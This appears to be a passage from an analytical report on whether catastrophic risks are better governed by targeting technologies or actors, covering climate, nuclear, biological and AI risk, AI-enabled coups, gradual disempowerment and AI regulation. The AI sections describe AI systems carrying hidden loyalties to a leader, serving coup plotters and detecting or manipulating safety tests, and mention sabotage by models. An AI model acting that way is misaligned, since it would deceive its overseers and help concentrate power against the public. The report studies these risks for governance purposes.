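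Bostrom's type 2b, in which a great many people each do something slightly damaging, explains why drivers buy petrol but not why an oil company would pay to mislead them. The pursuit of profit explains that, but several rival companies behaved in much the same way, which suggests that owning oil reserves mattered more than any one executive's character. In this report's terms, the pursuit of profit was therefore as much an incentive as a motive.

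### Kemp's Agents of Doom

Kemp introduced the phrase "Agents of Doom" in a 2021 article for BBC Future, where he argued that most catastrophic risk comes from a few states, militaries and companies. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, announced the article with a quotation in which Kemp traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power". In later remarks in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he names the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry, and calls such organisations "psychopathic", though his argument does not require any of them to want a disaster.

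Russia and the United States own about 87% of the world's nuclear warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its *Yearbook 2025* that Russia had 5,459 and the United States 5,177, out of a total of 12,241. But the risk a country poses isn't proportional to the number of warheads it owns. India and Pakistan own about 3% between them, yet if models of nuclear winter are right, a war between the two could still cause a worldwide famine.

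Kemp reports that ten emitters account for more than three-quarters of cumulative emissions. This is consistent with the Global Carbon Project's data, in which the United States, the European Union and China alone account for more than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1850. But the figures on emissions are harder to interpret, because those three have more than two billion inhabitants.

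CDP's *Carbon Majors Report 2017* is also often cited for linking 100 fossil fuel producers to 71% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. Most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel, and the report counted China's whole coal industry as a single producer. Kemp also cites Oxfam's finding that the richest 1% of people caused 15% of emissions between 1990 and 2015, more than twice as much as the poorest half of humanity. That 1% was about 63 million people with incomes above roughly $100,000 a year, including many doctors and engineers who had no influence on energy policy.

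Who counts as responsible for climate change therefore depends on whether we look at extracting fuel, burning it or lobbying against limits on it. Kemp's phrase "a small, powerful band" fits the lobbyists best. It also fits the leading AI developers, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. It would fit biological risk much less well if AI enabled about two million science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus, as Righetti's scenario assumes.

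Kemp takes hope from this concentration, because a few culprits should be easier to target than eight billion people. But he also says the same organisations have played a leading part in preventing action against them, so each may be hard to influence. Removing one might also change little. If a government closed one oil company while demand stayed the same, other oil companies would sell more.

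### The people who study the risk

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, extend the criticism to researchers who study existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and serves the interests of elites who add to the danger. Part of their evidence is Bostrom's later definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war.

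Cremer and Kemp connect this outlook to dividing risk by technology. Researchers who assume that nobody can stop technological progress tend to list hazards and ask which inventions should come first. They seldom examine who creates the hazards, or the political and economic reasons for creating them. Their example is Ord, who ranks AI as the greatest risk but recommends research on aligned AI instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp add that billionaires and millionaires provide a disproportionate share of the field's money and often advise it.

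Cremer and Kemp cite weather modification as evidence that governments can abandon a technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. An international convention banned the hostile use of such methods in 1976, and they think it curtailed further research.

They also fear that warnings about extinction could give powerful people more power. Governments often use emergencies to escape normal legal limits. Fear of nuclear war, for example, helped to justify letting the US president order a nuclear attack alone. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and have 70 million people dead within 25 minutes. Emergency powers also may not save lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when the executive used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the severity of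 each disaster.

Defenders of the field can answer several of these points. A rich donor's support for a research programme does not show that its conclusions are wrong. Some organisations funded by technology fortunes have asked for more than safer AI. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Bostrom's differential technological development also includes slowing dangerous technologies, so it differs from a ban partly in degree. Weather modification was easy to give up as a weapon because nobody had shown that it could win a war.

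Cremer and Kemp's point about method does not depend on who pays for the research, because anyone can check that the best-known tables of existential risk leave out the actors. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to keep studying hazards, but also to study what produces them and to let more people help decide which risks are worth accepting.

### A catastrophe without a weapon

Whether a permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe depends on what people value, because calling a future dystopian requires some idea of a good one. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with futures that most moral theories would reject, and lasting totalitarian rule is a strong candidate.

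*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers why totalitarian governments have not lasted longer. One reason is that the successors to Stalin and Mao were less committed to total control. Another is that people could see from freer and richer countries that they were missing something. New technology could delay succession, for example if medicine kept a dictator alive for centuries, and a single world government would leave no other countries for comparison.

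Caplan guessed how likely it was that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
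| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These numbers are one economist's judgement, but they show why the danger is hard to classify by technology. The number of countries changes his estimate by a factor of 250. Genetic screening lowers the estimate if parents control it and raises it if governments do, so even the direction of its effect depends on which actor controls it.

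Advanced AI could remove another protection, which is that anyone who wants to seize power needs the help of soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials would let a much smaller group take power.

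Suppose a plot needs 1,000 helpers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the plot needs only 10 helpers, the chance is about 90%. The example exaggerates how fragile a plot is, because real plots can survive some refusals and people watch what others do before deciding.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways control over AI could become dangerous. A government or company might build systems that obey its leader even when the leader breaks the law. Someone might give a system a loyalty hidden from its other users. Or a few people might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

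To reduce these dangers, they propose that developers design AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that military systems follow the law. They also call for independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties and for stronger security to stop insiders from adding them. They would give several institutions access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no one group has an overwhelming advantage.

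The last safeguard could conflict with protection against terrorists, because each additional group with access might misuse it. Sharing access among a few accountable institutions avoids part of this problem. A rule that AI systems must obey the law gives limited protection against a ruler who can rewrite the law. Sceptics can add that the whole argument depends on AI systems replacing people in armies and ministries, which physical work, slow procurement and distrust of new technology may delay for years. The delay would give institutions time to adopt safeguards, but it would not remove the incentive to seize power later.

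In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also assessed the danger of AI-assisted seizures of power actor by actor. He was most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, but he included democratic governments and AI companies, and acknowledged that this was awkward for someone in his position. All of these threats could accurately be labelled "AI", but a legislature would not learn from that label whose power it needed to check.

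### Does anyone intend it?

A coup has plotters, so the actor-specific framing suits it. Writers on AI disagree about whether concentrated power usually comes about in this way. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 earlier classifications. They recorded whether each description blamed people or AI, and whether it presented the harm as intentional. For the category "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", the results were:

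| Presented as | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Intentional | 35% |
| Unintentional | 33% |
| Other, usually because the intent was unclear | 31% |

The near tie may reflect very few documents. The percentages Slattery and colleagues publish for this category are consistent with about 50 descriptions. If so, the first two rows differ by only one description. People are the stated cause in 69% of the descriptions, and AI systems in only 6%. People are also the stated cause in every description that presents the concentration of power as intentional.

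Slattery and colleagues use "intentional" for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the term could cover a company that foresaw gaining too much influence and did not mind. The category is also broad, since it includes both unequal distribution of profits and the loss of political freedom. The repository counts what people have written, so it does not measure how likely each kind of harm is. But it does show that experts have not settled on an account in which a bad actor causes these harms, so harms without such an actor are an important test for the actor-specific framing.

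### Harms that nobody wants

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk is the most direct challenge to looking for someone to blame. They argue that people who think only about misuse and accidents focus on the last step before the harm, such as a person misusing a system or the system failing. The remedies that follow, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous products and punishment for offenders, do little if rivalry would push even careful, well-meaning people to take the same risk.

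The concept of structural risk adds relationships between actors to the analysis, but actors also create and maintain these relationships. Two governments that sign an arms control agreement change the situation they both face, and whether they sign depends partly on what they want.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, add the weaknesses of the society that a danger strikes. They borrow a formula from research on disasters:

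existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In a pandemic, the virus would be the hazard. Public distrust of health authorities would be a vulnerability, because it could lead people to refuse a vaccine, and crowded travel routes would increase exposure. Nobody has units for multiplying these factors, but the formula is still useful because it shows that a government that can neither eliminate the virus nor stop a terrorist from releasing it can still reduce vulnerability and exposure.

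Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. Some are part of being human or of where people live, such as needing food or being confined to one planet. Some persist because nobody has acted, and others result from acting badly. A few are deliberate. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which left each country's people exposed so that neither side would dare to attack. Analysing risk by actor can work for the deliberate cases, but it works poorly when an institution is missing because nobody thought to create it.

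This approach also shows why fixing one hazard may not be enough. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance could help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or make nuclear war more likely by revealing where countries hide their missiles. They worry that politicians will adopt a simple technical fix and then neglect slower reforms.

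In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. In the *decisive* one, a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. In the *accumulative* one, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken the institutions people depend on, until an event that society could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse.

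A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the second path. Let R measure a society's resilience, and let the yearly chance of a shock too large for it to survive be 1/R. If R starts at 1,000, the chance is 0.1%. If small harms reduce R by 5% a year, the risk doubles in about 14 years and reaches 1% a year after about 45, even though the shocks have not grown. An investigator who looked only at the last shock might blame a bank failure or a disputed election and overlook the thousands of people who had helped to weaken the society beforehand.

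Kasirzadeh's account considers how risk develops over time and connects existential risk with harms that researchers usually study separately. It is hard to test because nobody knows where the threshold for collapse lies, a question Kasirzadeh leaves to other work. Societies also repair themselves, and in the model the risk would never rise if people restored resilience as fast as AI eroded it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that might happen without even a final shock. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers, and culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. If AI systems took over more of these roles, people could lose much of their bargaining power. They might still have the vote, but it might matter less as companies and officials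 relied on AI to decide policy and shape public opinion. This would be an existential catastrophe if people permanently lost the ability to influence their own future.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue. These governments need less tax from their citizens, and political scientists have often found them less responsive to citizens' wishes. The comparison supports the mechanism, but the outcome is not inevitable. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. People could also own the AI systems, tax their profits or ask AI advisers to warn them when they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that competition would weaken these defences, because a company or country that kept people involved could fall behind one that did not.

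The coup and the gradual loss of influence have the same underlying cause, which is that powerful institutions no longer need ordinary people, but only the coup requires someone who wants to exploit this. In gradual disempowerment, humanity could lose control even if AI systems do what their owners ask and no one plots against anyone. Checking leaders' motives would not prevent that, but laws that kept institutions dependent on human consent might help against both threats.

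### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's recent history shows how hard it can be to separate a company's motives from competitive pressure. In 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind the capabilities of its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on slowing progress.

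Competition can explain both decisions. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and influence while its competitors build similar systems anyway. If those competitors are less careful, its pause might increase the risk. Someone who believed this would abandon a promise to stop alone and ask everyone to stop together. The reported exception for a company with a significant lead also fits this explanation, because a leader can wait without falling behind.

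But the same events are consistent with a company that mainly wants revenue and influence. Dropping the pledge protected its business immediately, while calling for everyone to slow down requires little of it until others agree. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to only the first on its own. Ten days after the essay appeared, it released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. Competition also cannot explain why Anthropic's founders chose to enter the race.

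However, in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. So it was willing to stop some work without waiting for its competitors, though this was much less than a pause in development.

A simple example shows why its behaviour so far cannot settle the matter. Imagine two companies, one cautious and one ambitious, and score each outcome by how much the company would like it, with higher numbers better:

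| | If rivals pause | If rivals continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious company | Pausing 3, continuing 2 | Pausing 0, continuing 1 |
| Ambitious company | Pausing 3, continuing 4 | Pausing 0, continuing 1 |

The cautious company and the ambitious one both continue if their rivals do. Both could also sincerely call for a general pause, since each prefers everyone pausing to everyone continuing. They act differently only if their rivals stop, in which case the cautious company stops too, while the ambitious one continues so that it can get ahead.

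Competition seems the better explanation of the February change in particular, because the new condition refers directly to competitors. But Anthropic wrote that condition, and a company has as much reason as a government to present its choices as forced. Knowing its motives would matter most under an agreement to slow down, since an ambitious member would be tempted to cheat.

No such agreement has yet tested the company. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. On 29 September both companies signed a White House accord with four others. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary, and a company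 could follow all of those terms without slowing down.

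## What controls on technologies and on actors have achieved

The White House accord calls for six companies to change how they run themselves. Governments can also restrict what dangerous actors need, such as plutonium, synthetic DNA or computing power. Supporters of the technology-specific framing expect such restrictions to work better, because it is easier to find and guard materials than to detect and control intentions.

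### Large cuts and substitutes

Suppose 1,000 actors each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. Halving the danger hardly helps:

| Change | Actors | Chance for each | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% |
| Half as many actors | 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
| Half the chance for each | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
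| A hundredth as many actors | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| A hundredth of the chance for each | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| A tenth of both | 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

As with the apocalyptic residual, the size of the cut matters more than whether it comes from fewer actors or a lower chance for each. A tenfold cut in both works as well as a hundredfold cut in one, and will probably take less effort if each further improvement is harder than the last.

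This example assumes that blocked actors give up. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that one determined actor appears, who would succeed half the time with technology A and 40% of the time with technology B. Without controls, the risk is 20% × 50%, or 10%. Banning A lowers it only to 8%, because the actor switches to B. Halving the chance that such an actor appears lowers it to 5%. The ban would be the better policy only if the actor's best alternative worked less than a quarter of the time, and it would remove the whole risk if there were no alternative.

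Attackers do switch methods. American airports began screening all passengers for weapons in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler later found that other kinds of hostage-taking had increased. Counting hijackings alone would therefore exaggerate the benefit of screening, though it may still have helped, since the incidents that replaced hijackings may have killed fewer people.

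### Guarding nuclear material

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use. They treat 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. As far as the public record shows, no terrorist group has obtained that much. This is probably the best result of any control on a dangerous technology, although few groups have tried to obtain the material.

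Controls on states have a mixed record. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at one of the declared sites that inspectors regularly visited. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

In 1992, inspectors in North Korea analysed samples and concluded that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal froze plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and went on to build nuclear bombs. Inspectors could detect a likely violation, but North Korea's restraint depended on what its government was offered and what it feared.

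Insiders can also defeat controls on material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute, stole about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium over several months, in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. Police found the uranium by chance after arresting him with neighbours who had stolen some batteries. Better scales and closer attention to staff would both have helped.

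### Checking orders for DNA

Biology has no material as scarce as plutonium, but many projects depend on synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) describes how the US government used this dependence. Suppliers to federally funded projects had to attest that they checked whether an ordered sequence was dangerous and whether the customer had a legitimate use for it, so even this control on a material involved a judgement about the buyer.

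Batalis found that most American oversight of biological research applied only to federally funded work. The main exception was the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires every organisation in the country that holds certain dangerous pathogens to register, whoever funds it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the screening requirement in January 2025, and in May told officials to revise or replace the screening rules.

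Tests of screening have been discouraging. In 2024, researchers at MIT reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and that 36 had shipped them. Fragments are far from a working virus. Experts had also designed the order to get past the checks, so the test is weak evidence of how many less skilled people the checks would stop.

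Suppliers can also fix weaknesses in their screening once they know about them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Unlike locked storage, screening can also lead investigators to the customer who placed a flagged order.

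There is no well-documented public case in which screening stopped an attack. That could mean that it deters attackers, that it misses them, or that hardly anyone has tried.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapon, but it cannot ban the organisms outright because vaccine researchers need many of them. Instead, it prohibits holding them in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same vial can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what its owners plan to do with it. The treaty also created no body to inspect for compliance.

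The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that workers had failed to replace a filter. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

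Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, so mistrust probably helped the programme continue.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed to stop the Soviet Union's weapons programme. The Soviet Union was the member that mattered most, because few other governments could have run a programme on that scale. Nobody knows how many governments the treaty has restrained. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not cause that decision. In 2001 the US government rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they would not catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets.

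### Screening people

Organisations that handle the most dangerous materials screen their staff. In the mid-1970s the US armed forces removed about 5,000 people a year from nuclear duties, roughly 4% of those who held them, often for drug abuse. Nobody has detonated an American nuclear weapon without authorisation. But the weapons also have coded locks, and no one may handle them alone, so it is impossible to tell from this record how much screening contributed. It is also unknown how many of the people removed would have caused harm.

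The case of the 2001 anthrax letters shows that officials can overlook warning signs in one person and wrongly suspect another. Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom investigators eventually blamed, kept his access to anthrax despite a long history of psychiatric trouble. A panel that later reviewed his records concluded that this history should have disqualified him. Ivins killed himself before any trial, so no court tested the case against him. Before the FBI focused on him, officials had publicly named another scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a "person of interest". Hatfill lost his job, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million.

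A physical control can help the wrong person if nobody has considered who will be on each side of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that hijackers could not break down. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked his captain out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as its designers intended, but screening had failed to identify Lubitz as a danger. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, and he had hidden this from his employer.

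### Sanctions and policing

Sanctions can reduce both a government's capability and its incentive to use that capability. The best-known study, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counted about a third of more than 200 cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition had counted as successes and accepted only five. Much of the disagreement is about whether governments gave way because of sanctions, because of force, or for reasons of their own.

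Sanctions and inspections probably helped to stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons programmes after 1991, but ordinary Iraqis suffered severe hardship. Controls that rely on incentives last only as long as both sides expect the bargain to hold. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

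Police can sometimes stop a group without understanding its weapon. RISE, the Chicago group that wanted to repopulate the Earth, collapsed in 1972 after two recruits informed on it. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons work ended when Japanese police raided the group after the subway attack. Arrest prevents people from using any weapon, so they can't switch to a substitute as they might if a single technology were banned. But police can act only if somebody notices the group.

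Police action can also provoke the attacks it is meant to prevent. Aum's leaders attacked the subway partly to disrupt police raids that they had learned were coming.

Searching for dangerous people can harm innocent ones. In 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was travelling home, because her name was on the US no-fly list. A court did not establish until 2014 that an FBI agent had filled in a form wrongly. That year, a government oversight board examined the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

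Controls on materials also have drawbacks, such as delays to research, but guarding a plutonium store does not require accusing anyone. This is an advantage of starting from the technology, and it is largest when almost everyone under suspicion would be innocent.

### Adversaries who adapt

An earthquake does not move to another city because engineers have strengthened the buildings in this one. Analysts can therefore estimate its probability separately from the damage it would do. They often write

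risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where the threat is the chance of the event, vulnerability is the chance that defences fail, and consequence is the resulting loss. This also suits many accidents, because a worn filter does not respond to the precautions around it.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) objects to calculating terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Attackers look for targets that are both weak and valuable, so defending one target changes the chance of an attack on another. The three terms therefore depend on one another, and analysts have to estimate them together.

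In the example with technologies A and B, an analyst who assumed that the actor would always choose A would credit the ban with removing the whole 10% risk, although it removed only 2 percentage points. Analysts can also underestimate a ban's effect. If the ban discouraged a quarter of such actors from trying at all, the risk would fall to 15% × 40%, or 6%. An analyst who allowed for switching but ignored deterrence would then credit the ban with removing 2 points when it had removed 4.

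Rarity is a separate difficulty that also affects natural hazards. The Council gives the example of an earthquake that breaches the levees of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin delta and lets in salt water, which could interrupt much of southern California's water supply for nine months. Analysts have no earlier case to learn from, but an earthquake, unlike an attacker, does not adapt to their plans.

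The Council recommended that the department explore game theory, which models how each side responds to the other, and methods that update the probability of an attack as evidence arrives. It accepted that complete game-theoretic models could not yet handle realistic problems. Specialists disagreed about whether ordinary probabilities could still be useful for a narrowly defined attack. JASON, a group that advises the US Defense Department, argued in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have never happened.

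Since nobody can say when an earthquake will strike, officials have concentrated on stronger buildings and faster recovery. The National Research Council thought counter-terrorism might learn from this. For example, hospitals that can cope with any epidemic are useful whichever pathogen an attacker chooses. The Council also wanted the department to build up its social science expertise. A terrorist group's plans may exist only in the heads of a few people, whereas armies usually write down and practise their methods.

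### Rules for advanced AI

Current rules for AI combine the two framings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* pairs deliberate misuse with checks on customers, and dangers from a model's competence with tests of what it can do. AI companies had already begun to write such rules for themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

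Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, is law, though its main duties have not started. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed that regulators should start from the developer. The table compares what brings each rule into play:

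| Source of the rule | Feature of the technology | Actor specified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helps to make and use chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces scarce, world-leading expertise | A well-resourced team |
| OpenAI, "High" biological and chemical risk | Helps to create known threats | Novices |
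| OpenAI, "High" cyber risk | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for weaknesses to exploit | None |
| Illinois General Assembly | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations | For most duties, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match those of the most advanced models | The model's provider |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | General-purpose AI research | A developer that spends over $1 billion a year on it |

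Companies specify the user because how much a model helps depends on what the user already knows. A world-leading specialist may learn nothing from a model that would give a beginner most of what they need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's definition of a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's test compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

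The expected user also determines how strong the safeguards must be. At its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft of a model. At the higher threshold, it wants security that would probably defeat a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The description of that actor has changed. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that the company added a threshold in March 2025 for helping "moderately resourced state programs".

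These thresholds concern what users could do, and they include no estimate of how many of them want a weapon. Motive matters more in enforcement. Anthropic's filters block certain requests, but the company exempts some trusted users, so its staff have to decide whom to trust.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that a new model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "High" on the company's scale. A threshold based on technology can therefore be hard to apply, even for the company that built the model. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A model that did so would be more like the adaptive adversaries the National Research Council described than like a faulty machine.

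Some rules treat AI as a possible actor. Anthropic has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The Illinois act covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

The same act defines developers as people and nongovernmental organisations only, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A government that trained its own model to help it seize power would therefore be outside the act's scope.

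Illinois developers above the revenue threshold must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028 they must also publish and follow a plan to manage catastrophic risk, and pay for an annual independent audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the thresholds as materially identical to those in California and New York. A start-up that had raised $2 billion but sold nothing would escape most of these duties, however capable its model was.

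The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend the law's thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. The Center wants the US Congress to commission a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which could also change over time.

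Legislators have based regulatory thresholds on computing power because it is convenient. CSET, a Georgetown University centre, explains that training compute is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, strongly correlated with capability. A high threshold also spares small developers from regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this correlation is weakening. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved by using more computing power on each answer, and a smaller version that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. The smaller version almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold that California legislators had proposed that year. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power that developers use to generate training data.

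A law could name dangerous capabilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not come from any single model, such as a company letting a foreign government steal an important algorithm or failing to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight.

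The proposed $1 billion spending threshold is based on actors only in a limited sense. It identifies companies with the means to build the most capable systems, whether they are careful or reckless. This is practical because an accountant can check spending, and nobody has to prove what an executive wants. Further rules could still address how covered companies behave. Writers in Lawfare discuss another approach, a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every leading developer. Critics fear that the industry would control this body.

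Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that regulating large developers would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones. Governments might then consider strict limits on who could own or use such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation, and warn that they would threaten personal liberty. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, probably with the help of the most advanced AI, whose developers would still need oversight.
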